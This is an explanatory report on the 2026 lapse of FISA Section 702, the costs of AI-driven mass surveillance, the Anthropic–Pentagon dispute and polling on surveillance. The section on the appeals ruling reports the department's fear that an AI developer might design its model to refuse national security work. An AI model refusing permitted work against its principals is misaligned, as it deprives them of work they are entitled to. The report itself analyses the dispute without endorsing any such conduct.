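A deal looked close at the start of June. Tom Cotton, by now a senator and chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a three-year extension, and the committee's top Democrat, Mark Warner, seemed ready to back it. On 2 June Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no intelligence background and had referred several of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats said they would rather let Section 702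 lapse.

On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the extension. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) lists seven Republicans who joined the Democrats, among them Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Josh Hawley. One Democrat, John Fetterman, voted with the Republican leaders.

Six days later the House voted on a short extension without changes, under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The extension needed 278 votes and got 198, with 218 against. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it (Roll Call (2026), in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called it a "show vote" that Republicans knew they would lose. Hours later Trump announced a different nominee for the permanent post, but the House had already left for recess. EFF marked the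 expiry with a post titled *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026).

### Why collection continues until March 2027

Congress had planned for a lapse with transition rules that let any order or directive already in force continue until its own expiry date. The FISA court had approved the latest certifications for a year on 17 March 2026, so surveillance can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

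Some supporters of renewal feared that companies would refuse to cooperate. Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said nobody had ever tested the point in court. That was not quite right, because Yahoo refused to comply in 2008, when the law that preceded Section 702 had expired, and the FISA court ordered it to obey. Congress later clarified the transition rule. A company that refuses now risks fines of $250,000 a day, while one that complies keeps its protection from customers' lawsuits. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a June note from the Congressional Research Service, likewise describes the directives, the court's oversight and the legal protection as still in force.

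Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, said in remarks carried by Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

The bigger change would come when the certifications run out. The government would then generally have to show the FISA court probable cause for each target. In 2025 it had 606 targets under individual orders and almost 350,000 under Section 702, so most of the present surveillance could not continue under individual orders. Officials might look for another way to continue it, and on 6 June Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

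The lapse also removed some protection. It repealed the whole part of FISA that contained Section 702, including the rule, also from 2008, that agencies need a court order to target Americans abroad.

### The position in early December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that Congress should renew the law before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards. Warner also wanted a renewal this year. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress in a November letter to restore the law, and warned that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

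Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Politico the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Members would then have to accept the surveillance power or vote against the whole bill, and might get no vote on requiring a warrant. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress opposing the plan. They called it "a serious procedural and substantive failure" and asked for a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers.

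Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and EFF expected a vote on the bill in the second week of December.

### What caused the lapse

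Public pressure probably had little to do with it. *A key intelligence law expires in April*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that most Americans don't discuss surveillance renewals over dinner. Privacy advocates told Sledge that Himes and Warner were defying the midterm voters, but nothing suggests that many people based their votes on this issue.

The Pulte dispute explains the timing much better. In 2024, 147 House Democrats voted to renew Section 702, but in June 2026 only seven did. Republican opposition fell from 88 votes to 19 over the same period. The 2024 bill contained reforms and ran for two years, while the 2026 bill was a stopgap. Even so, the parties had again moved in opposite directions when the presidency changed hands, as they had between 2006 and 2013. Himes objected to the person in charge, comparing giving Pulte these powers to putting "a machine gun in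 the hand of a 5-year-old". By November, after Pulte's brief spell in the job had ended, Himes wanted the law back.

Republican rebels could not have caused the lapse alone. If all 19 in the House had voted for the extension, it would have had 217 votes, 61 short of two-thirds. In the Senate, the seven rebels' votes would have raised the total to 54, short of the 60 a bill normally needs to overcome a filibuster.

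Supporters of a warrant in both parties had more influence in the months before Pulte. They had tied a House vote in 2024, so Republican leaders risked losing if they allowed a warrant amendment in 2026. The leaders repeatedly brought up bills that members could not amend, and failed to pass them. Without that deadlock, Congress would probably have passed a long renewal in April, and Democrats would not have had a June deadline to use.

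The transition rule also made it easier to vote no. Democrats could punish Trump over Pulte while Jamie Raskin, their senior member on the House Judiciary Committee, assured people that surveillance would "continue unchanged". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought House members would not have gone home for a week if they believed the threat was real. Congress has not yet faced a vote on Section 702 in which a no would stop the collection within days. If the defence bill leaves Section 702 out, the first such vote could come in March.

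## AI surveillance becomes a public issue, 2026

American agencies collect more under Section 702 than anyone could read, so analysts search it for the few messages worth reading. Police have a similar problem with cameras, because a person needs about an hour to watch an hour of footage. For decades, this shortage of human attention protected most people from surveillance that the law allowed.

AI removes much of the human work of reviewing surveillance data. A model can read a message or describe a photograph without a person first deciding that it matters. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical" and that the law had not caught up.

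### What it would cost to watch every camera

In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, estimated the cost of having AI watch every surveillance camera in the United States. Patel was not neutral, as he joined a court brief that month in support of the AI company Anthropic. He assumed there were 100 million cameras and that a model would process one frame from each every ten seconds. AI companies charge by the "token", a small unit of text or image, and Patel assumed 1,000 tokens per frame at $0.10 per million tokens.

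At one frame every ten seconds, each camera would supply about 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens, which would cost $315. The total for 100 million cameras would be about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounded to $30 billion.

Human guards would cost far more. If each guard watched ten screens at once, the country would need about 44 million full-time guards, roughly a quarter of its workforce. At $20 an hour, they would cost about $1.75 trillion a year.

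Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each.

| Change | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| A more capable model at $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |
| A price of $0.01 per million tokens | $3.2 billion |
| The system skips nine frames in ten because nothing has changed | $3.2 billion |
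| Only Flock's 120,000 plate-reading cameras | $38 million |

The camera count is reasonable. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a court brief that put the number at about 70 million in 2018. The price is much less certain. Each ten-cent increase in the price of a million tokens adds $31.5 billion to the yearly cost, and the best models cost many times more than the cheapest. Patel's figure also leaves out the cost of the text the model would write about each frame, which companies usually charge for at a higher rate.

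Capturing one frame every ten seconds also makes it hard to follow anyone. A person walks about 14 metres in that time and a car in town covers about 140, so both could pass a camera between frames. The government would get a rough description of what was happening in most places for $30 billion, but it would still need face recognition or plate readers to identify people.

The main obstacle is access to the cameras. Most belong to shops, landlords and households, and the government has no live connection to them. Flock's network of linked police cameras is an exception. At Patel's price, a model could monitor the whole network for little more than the $30 million one Texas agency spent on Flock.

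Records are much cheaper to process than video. Suppose an agency bought location, shopping and property records on each of 270 million American adults, with 100,000 tokens per person, about the length of a novel. At Patel's price, a model could read them all for $2.7 million. If people did the reading at five hours a file, it would take about 675,000 of them a year. Encryption would not prevent this, because the companies selling the records can read them.

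### The clause the Pentagon wanted removed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed history of the relationship. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let defence users do things its ordinary customers could not, such as offensive cyber operations, but it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and kill targets without human oversight. According to a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion, the Pentagon accepted both bans in the summer of 2025.

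These bans existed only in the contract, so they did not bind the government in its dealings with other suppliers. They were not a technical win, because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

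Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, using powers Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The military also kept using Claude in its operations in the Middle East (WBUR, 2026).

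OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break. The deal included what OpenAI presented as a "safety layer". Amodei, who had a competitive interest in criticizing the deal, called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in filing a brief in support of Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity.

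### What "lawful" would have allowed

WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If he was right about the law, Anthropic's clause forbade only what was already illegal, and Americans would have lost nothing if it had been removed.

Amodei disputed the premise, telling the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

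Recent history supports Amodei on this point. Congress has not stopped agencies from buying Americans' location records from data brokers. The Justice Department defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records as lawful, so in 2013 an "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed it.

The Pentagon's better argument was about who should judge whether a particular analysis counts as mass surveillance. Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a "veto". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company "may criticize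 the government and decline its business", but argued that the military could not depend on a supplier that kept control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker one for forbidding contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude.

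### Where the courts, the companies and Congress stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and noted that the government tests each new version before using it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

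A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. That fear concerns future models, so Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter installed ones does not fully address it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority saw "ample support" for the department's conclusion.

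The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

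In both rulings, the judges decided how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans in bulk. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, the Pentagon can still buy a different model without the clause.

Industry sided with Anthropic in court, much as it had opposed the Clipper chip. Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief in the Washington case, including CCIA, which had lobbied against Senator Gregg's encryption plan in 2001. They were probably concerned about the punishment, which could fall on any company that argued with a government customer. That concern gave them no particular reason to want a law on surveillance.

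Congress has done little. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Congress has made more progress on the weapons side of the dispute than on surveillance. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision on human control of lethal force to the annual defence bill. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later called for wider protections in the same bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The bill may also include the renewal of Section 702.

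### Polls taken during the dispute

Two organisations paid the polling firm Morning Consult to ask about AI surveillance while the dispute was in the news. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for rules on AI, gives the full questions and results of a survey of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March.

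In the February poll, 54% said AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous and violated privacy and civil liberties, while 30% saw it as necessary for safety. Among Republicans, 45% called it too dangerous and 40% called it necessary. Among Democrats, 63% called it too dangerous.

The same poll asked about six dangers from AI, and between 53% and 56% of respondents were "very concerned" about each. The figure was 53% for both government mass surveillance and foreign countries using AI against the American military. Respondents may have been reacting to AI in general, so the poll is weak evidence of concern about surveillance in particular.

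ARI began its question on concern with "Some experts warn that powerful artificial intelligence tools could enable unprecedented government surveillance". In response, 47% were very concerned and 29% somewhat concerned, though the introduction probably raised both numbers. When ARI asked more plainly in the same survey whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", 62% said no and 24% said yes.

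Support was lower for actual rules. In ARI's survey, 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools and 26% opposed them, though the question did not specify the limits. In ITIF's survey, 46% wanted AI surveillance only of specific targets and only with a warrant, although 70% thought using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. ITIF's memo does not list the other answer options, so some of the remaining 54% may have wanted a stricter limit, such as a complete ban.

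ARI also asked what the government should do if an AI company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Negotiating limits or safeguards was chosen by 41%, while 12% would compel the company, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country and 31% were not sure. Respondents could not choose to have the government leave the company alone and buy elsewhere, so the 41% is a poor measure of sympathy for Anthropic. When ITIF asked whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, 53% said yes and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

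Many Republicans disliked the surveillance but sided with the government against the company. In ITIF's poll, 54% of Republicans supported using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply, compared with 28% of Democrats. Party loyalty may explain part of the difference, as with NSA surveillance under Bush and Obama.

### Who people think should be watched

YouGov surveyed 1,003 adult citizens online on 15–18 June, in the week after Section 702 lapsed. Most of the questions were about government surveillance in general, not AI. The results by party can show large differences, but each group had only about 280 to 370 people, so gaps of less than ten points could easily be chance.

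| Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Americans' phone and internet data is an unnecessary intrusion | 59% | 73% | 56% | 49% |
| It is justified to combat terrorism and crime | 20% | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| Would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism | 34% | 30% | 25% | 48% |
| Would not | 38% | 40% | 44% | 29% |
| Technology companies should never share data with the FBI | 16% | 16% | 21% | 9% |
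| They should never share data with ICE | 31% | 45% | 37% | 9% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of surveillance | 31% | 4% | 19% | 69% |

At least 14% of the sample would give up privacy for safety but did not call current data collection justified. A government could win some of them over by persuading them that its AI prevented attacks.

Republicans were the most tolerant of surveillance, but even they were more likely to call the collection an intrusion than justified, by 49% to 31%. Democrats' answers depended heavily on the agency. Three times as many would never let companies share data with ICE as with the FBI.

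People also distinguish sharply between targets. Among respondents, 75% found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, 56% for illegal immigrants and 24% for US citizens. But 41% accepted it for political activists, 40% for gun owners and 34% for people who attend protests, and most people in these groups are US citizens. At least 17% of respondents therefore accepted monitoring activists but not citizens in general. Like the Americans who backed wiretaps after September 11, many probably imagined somebody else as the target.

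AI makes that distinction harder to maintain, because a system that searches everyone's data for suspects also processes the data of people who approve of it. The choice was not worded that way in any of the three polls.

YouGov's respondents backed a ban on police use of face recognition by 43% to 35%, with 22% unsure. But only 26% said the government should never use face recognition to monitor a citizen in public, so at least 17% wanted the ban without ruling out the practice. A majority, 52%, found such monitoring acceptable only when the person was under investigation for a crime, a position much closer to a warrant rule than to a ban.

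### Concern, rules and salience

The most quoted figures from the 2026 polls measure different things.

| What the question measured | Answer | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Very concerned about AI surveillance, after hearing that experts warn of it | 47% | March |
| Judgement | AI mass surveillance is too dangerous | 54% | February |
| Judgement | Data collection is an unnecessary intrusion | 59% | June |
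| Support for limits, unspecified | Limit the government's AI surveillance tools | 57% | March |
| Support for a specific rule | AI surveillance only of specific targets with a warrant | 46% | February |
| Support for a specific rule | Ban police use of face recognition | 43% | June |
| Support for a specific rule | Make the government disclose when and how AI is used in its decisions | 81% | June |
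| Attention | Had heard "a lot" about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon | 12% | February |

Majorities oppose AI surveillance in general, but neither specific restriction on it reached 50% support. Four in five voters supported the disclosure rule, perhaps because it would not stop the government from collecting or analysing anything. A politician could therefore satisfy most voters by voting for disclosure without limiting surveillance.

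None of the polls measured salience, for example by asking how AI surveillance ranked against prices or crime. The closest question asked how much people had heard about the dispute, and 56% said little or nothing. In ITIF's memo, 47% called the punishment of Anthropic overreach and 29% called it necessary, apparently among all respondents. If so, at least 32% of the sample took a side despite having heard little or nothing about the dispute.

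YouGov asked about one behavior, and a quarter of respondents said they had at some point held back a post or message because they feared the government might be monitoring it. That suggests surveillance affects how some people behave, but withholding posts and messages puts no pressure on Congress.

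## Explanations for weak political support, tested against the record

Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they disliked AI surveillance, but few pressed Congress to restrict it. This gap had existed for decades. In 1994 a majority valued the privacy of phone calls above the ability of police to wiretap them, and Congress passed CALEA anyway. In 2012 nearly two-thirds worried that the government was collecting too much information about people like them, and Congress renewed Section 702 without adding oversight.

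People may oppose surveillance only when the other party runs it, or only when they imagine themselves as the target. Others may sincerely want limits but do nothing to get them. Researchers have tested several of these explanations in experiments, but they mostly measured what people say and seldom whether they vote, donate or complain.

### Exit in place of voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people disappointed by a company or organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is usually easy for a customer, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Exit can therefore weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad school move their children elsewhere, the school loses its most persistent critics.

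Encryption may weaken political support by giving people a form of exit. On this theory, the people who care most about surveillance install Signal, feel safe and stop writing to Congress. *Shop Till You Drop?*, a review in The New Atlantis, discusses a similar idea from a book by the sociologist Andrew Szasz. He uses the term "inverted quarantine" for people buying private protection from a shared danger, as Americans did when they built fallout shelters in their gardens.

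If the theory is right, people who use privacy tools should be less politically active than similar people who don't. Yu and Shen (2021), in *The Relationship between Online Political Participation and Privacy Protection*, found the opposite in an August 2015 survey of 6,691 internet users in ten Asian societies, including Japan, India and Pakistan. Respondents reported which of nine precautions they had taken in the past year, from separate passwords to encrypted messages. They also answered questions about four political acts: signing a petition online, contacting an official, giving money to a cause and writing to an editor.

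Yu and Shen found that people who were more active in politics had also taken more precautions, even after allowing for age, sex, income and education. The standardised coefficient was 0.35. Someone one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more active in politics had taken about 0.8 more of the nine precautions, when the average was 4.5.

A single survey cannot show whether activism or the use of privacy tools came first. Activists may adopt tools because activism is risky, and people who care about politics may do more of both. Relying on tools could still reduce their activism a little without making them less active than everybody else. Most of the precautions were modest, and only about a quarter of respondents had tried to encrypt their email or messages.

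Interviews with people who use stronger tools give the theory no more support. *Contextual Intent*, a study of 40 activists in 33 left-leaning American groups, found that loosely organised groups doing risky work took the most care over digital privacy, while groups doing safer work tended not to think about it. In *Outcomes and Affordances*, Oltmann (2023) interviewed 96 people, mostly American men, who had chosen to use encryption. They described benefits that included freedom of speech as well as stopping surveillance. Neither study had a comparison group, but many of these people seem to have used encryption alongside political activity.

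Dowding and John found that people dissatisfied with public services were more likely to complain, vote and join collective action, but only slightly more likely to move away. Campaigners in the crypto wars behaved similarly. EFF paid for a codebreaking machine and helped found Let's Encrypt, and it was still lobbying over Section 702 in 2026. Eric Hughes fits the exit theory better because he preferred tools to laws, but he had never wanted the laws.

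Too few people turned to privacy tools to explain why everyone else stayed silent, either. After the Snowden disclosures, only 22% of Americans changed how they used technology even "somewhat". In the imaginary district of 1,000 voters, ten supporters of a limit and 40 opponents would change their vote over it. If all ten supporters installed Signal and lost interest, a representative who backed the limit would lose a net 40 votes instead of 30, so their exit would account for only a quarter of the loss.

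### Protection that people do not notice

Few people chose the encryption they now use. WhatsApp and Apple switched it on for them, so users may never have thought about it, or may assume the companies have dealt with surveillance. If this explanation is right, support for legal limits should fall as default encryption spreads.

*Usage Patterns of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2020) asked groups of 180 and 907 people in the United States, Britain and Germany about 43 ways of protecting privacy. Simple tools built into services were among the most used, and specialised tools were the least used. People who relied on the simple tools rated their ability to protect their privacy about as highly as users of the advanced ones. That would fit complacency as an explanation for weak political support, but the researchers did not ask what laws these people wanted.

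The closest experiments concern the environment. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2017), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes that companies had adopted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

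Large messaging services come fairly close to that condition, since many now encrypt by default, but data brokers do not come close. If the result carries over, encryption should have weakened demand for limits on reading messages but not for limits on buying location data. Nobody seems to have campaigned much harder over data brokers than over messages, though, and the plate-reader campaigns had the advantage of a visible target.

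The effect on support for regulation may not be reliable either. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) describes later research in which companies' voluntary efforts had no such effect. It adds that the earlier team had measured the largest effect for insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which few people have settled opinions. Opinions on surveillance law may be similarly unsettled. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) raises the opposite possibility, that a company's action persuades people that a problem is serious enough to need a law.

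Default encryption cannot have caused the weak support for limits on surveillance when Congress passed CALEA in 1994 and the Patriot Act in 2001, because hardly anybody had messages encrypted by default at the time. It could have prolonged that weak support in later years.

### What wording can explain

Pollsters can get very different answers about the same surveillance depending on how they word their questions, so wording may explain some of the apparent gap between public opinion and the law. Pew's 2013 experiment is strong evidence that wording matters. Pew randomly assigned which description of a programme each respondent heard, so apart from sampling error, the descriptions must have caused the differences in support.

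The most popular version of the question drew 25 points more support than the least popular. If the effects add together, mentioning court approval and terrorism accounts for 21 of those points, which leaves about 4 for the difference between metadata and content. Confusion over the term "metadata" probably doesn't explain why this effect was so small, because the phone question in Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013) used the phrase "data, such as date, time and phone numbers". The groups were too small for a precise estimate of the effect, but officials who stressed that they were "only" collecting metadata may have chosen their weakest argument.

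The government described the phone-records programme as collecting metadata with a court's approval to fight terrorism, which matched the most popular poll wording. Officials who defend surveillance can use the same phrases that raise support in a poll. Mentioning terrorism had about the same effect on Republicans and Democrats, and mentioning courts had a similar effect in every age group.

Question wording explains why polls disagree, but not why Congress left the programme alone for two more years. More people opposed the programme than favoured it in every version of the question, and the poll did not show how many of them would vote on the issue.

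### Party loyalty

Voters may judge surveillance by who is in charge of it. Newport, a Gallup scientist, calculated that net approval of the NSA's programmes fell 68 points among Republicans and rose 43 among Democrats between 2006 and 2013, as the presidency passed from Bush to Obama. If voters take their opinions from their party, the two sides will rarely oppose surveillance at the same time.

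*Security vs. civil liberties* (2023) tested this in Germany in June 2022 with 2,045 people who matched the population by age, gender and education. The experiment asked them to imagine a terrorist attack, after which politicians proposed monitoring phone calls, letters, emails and chats. The description randomly named the Greens, the far-right party AfD or no party. People then rated the proposal on a ten-point scale.

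Naming the Greens lowered a proposal's average rating by 0.49 points, and naming the AfD lowered it by 0.91. People who disliked the AfD rated its proposal about two points lower than everyone else did, and the gap for the Greens was 1.3. But people who liked a party rated its proposal no higher than neutral people did. The American reversal can fit this pattern, because Democrats who had disliked Bush's surveillance lost a reason to object when he left office.

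Party still cannot explain every change in opinion. Between October 2010 and July 2013, the share of Tea Party Republicans who worried more about lost liberties than about protection from terrorism rose from 20% to 55%, according to Pew Research Center. It also rose from 28% to 40% among other Republicans and from 33% to 42% among Democrats. Obama was president throughout, so the Snowden news is a better explanation for the rise in every group than a change of president.

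Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that on many issues voters responded to the content of a policy at least as much as to the party behind it. Party had the most influence when a policy was unfamiliar or did not clearly belong to the left or the right, and less when people knew what it would do. That could be why Section 702 divides people according to who is president. It could also be why Republican and Democratic towns in Arizona switched off their plate readers within hours of each other, since most voters know what a camera on their street does.

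### The belief that other people are the targets

Snowden hoped people would oppose government surveillance once they knew about it. In *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis*, Valentino, Neuner and colleagues (2020) suspected that knowledge would not be enough, because most people assume the government is watching somebody else. They ran a nationally representative American survey and two experiments.

In the survey, people knew more about surveillance than many observers presume, but neither their knowledge nor their personal interests had much to do with whether they supported it. Empathy for vulnerable groups they did not belong to strongly predicted opposition. In the experiments, that empathy also increased opposition, while information about actual surveillance practices did not.

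Other experiments suggest that some kinds of information do matter. *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) found that making people aware of how a government might misuse digital tools reduced support for those tools in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia. *Knowing Is Disturbing* reports a similar result from China, where information about digital control reduced support most among people who felt that it targeted them personally.

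These results are compatible if people already assume that surveillance exists and change their minds only when they can picture the harm. Valentino and colleagues told people what agencies did, while Karpa and Rochlitz raised the possibility of abuse. The plate-reader campaigns fit this explanation. They grew fastest after reports that police officers had used the cameras to follow former partners, and many residents who had objected earlier were worried about immigrants, not themselves.

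The German experiment also varied whom the proposal covered. Compared with a description that did not specify this, support was 0.57 points lower when the proposal covered every citizen and 0.66 points higher when it covered only suspects. YouGov found a similar gap in 2026, when three times as many Americans accepted monitoring suspected terrorists as monitoring citizens. In the German experiment, however, the gap was clear only among people who had read that the imaginary attack put them and their families in danger.

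Of the explanations for stated support, this one has some of the best experimental evidence. If it is correct, campaigners, who usually tell people that they are being watched themselves, may persuade more people with stories about other victims.

### Low salience

Many people favour limits on surveillance without caring much about them. Pollsters usually measure how much an issue matters by asking people, unprompted, to name the country's most important problem. The 2026 polls on AI surveillance did not include this question.

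Election results are a rough measure of public support for limits on surveillance. Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act, won re-election in 2004 and lost in 2010. Mark Udall of Colorado, a leading critic of the NSA, lost in 2014. Both were Democrats who lost in years when Republicans gained seats nationwide, so their defeats don't show that voters punished them for opposing surveillance, but the results don't show that voters rewarded them for it either.

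The House Democrats who let Section 702 lapse in June 2026 saw their party win control of both chambers that November. The vote did them no obvious harm, although the surveillance had not stopped, so voters had no failure to blame on them. Politicians may overestimate the danger of voting for limits. They usually fear being blamed for an attack, which would hurt a representative much more than a few complaints about privacy.

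Low salience fits the national record better than exit or invisible protection does, because it applies equally to 1994, 2012 and 2026. But it partly describes the problem rather than explaining it. It doesn't explain why residents of Wylie, Texas, petitioned their council over license plate readers when the issue barely registered in national elections. Part of the reason is probably that the council could remove the cameras with one vote.

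### Resignation and the privacy paradox

Some people may care a great deal about privacy but see no point in trying to protect it. In 2019 the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow called this "digital resignation": people want to control what companies know about them but feel that they can't. They argued that companies encourage the feeling, for instance by writing privacy policies that hardly anyone can understand. In 2017 Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable, who studied British reactions to the Snowden disclosures, used the term "surveillance realism" for a similar state, in which people feel uneasy about surveillance but can't imagine society without it.

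Resignation is one explanation for the "privacy paradox", the finding that people who say they value privacy do little to protect it. *Optional Data Disclosure and the Online Privacy Paradox* (2018), a British survey, found that an overwhelming majority were concerned about privacy and that 81% said they acted privately. Yet 72% had never encrypted an email, and fewer than 5% often used Tor, a browser that hides its users' location. The correlation between opinions and protective actions was −0.03, or almost no relationship.

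A near-zero correlation between concern and action is less surprising when almost all respondents are concerned, because concern then cannot separate those who act from those who don't. The survey also cannot distinguish resignation from laziness, or from the reasonable view that Tor is a nuisance.

The Asian survey is a sharper test because it measured both worry and confidence. Yu and Shen found that worry about the misuse of personal data had almost no relationship with taking precautions (a coefficient of 0.03), while confidence in using the internet had a coefficient of 0.13. A person who worries but feels incapable is unlikely to act, which is roughly what resignation predicts. But the survey measured confidence in finding information and fixing internet problems, not in changing the law.

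*Speaking Up or Opting Out* (Teodoro, Zuhlke and Switzer, 2022) comes closer to political resignation, though its subject is American tap water. When the water fails, ethnic and racial minorities are less likely to complain to the utility, which the researchers attribute to a history of marginalisation. People who expect officials to ignore them have less reason to complain.

The surge of cancelled Flock contracts in August 2026 suggests that resignation can fade quickly once people see others succeed, although new reports of abuse also contributed to the surge. Resignation also does not explain why a large minority approve of surveillance. In 2013, for example, 40% still approved of the NSA's programmes while believing that it had read or listened to their own communications.

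### Fear of attack

A rival explanation, in which technical wins play no role, is that people accept surveillance when they are frightened, whatever encryption they have, and politicians follow public opinion. The Cato Institute's *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* reports that fear of terrorism had barely faded 15 years after September 11, and treats public opinion as the main driver of counterterrorism policy.

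The London bombings of 7 July 2005 happened while interviewers were conducting the British Social Attitudes Survey, so researchers could test the effect of fear by comparing people who answered before and after the attack. *Wait and See?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2023) found little change in the first week. Over the following weeks, approval of measures that infringed privacy and legal rights rose sharply, then settled at a higher level than before. *Perceptions and Attitudes Following a Terrorist Shock* (Bozzoli and Müller, 2011), which studied the same bombings, linked how much danger people felt to their willingness to trade liberty for security.

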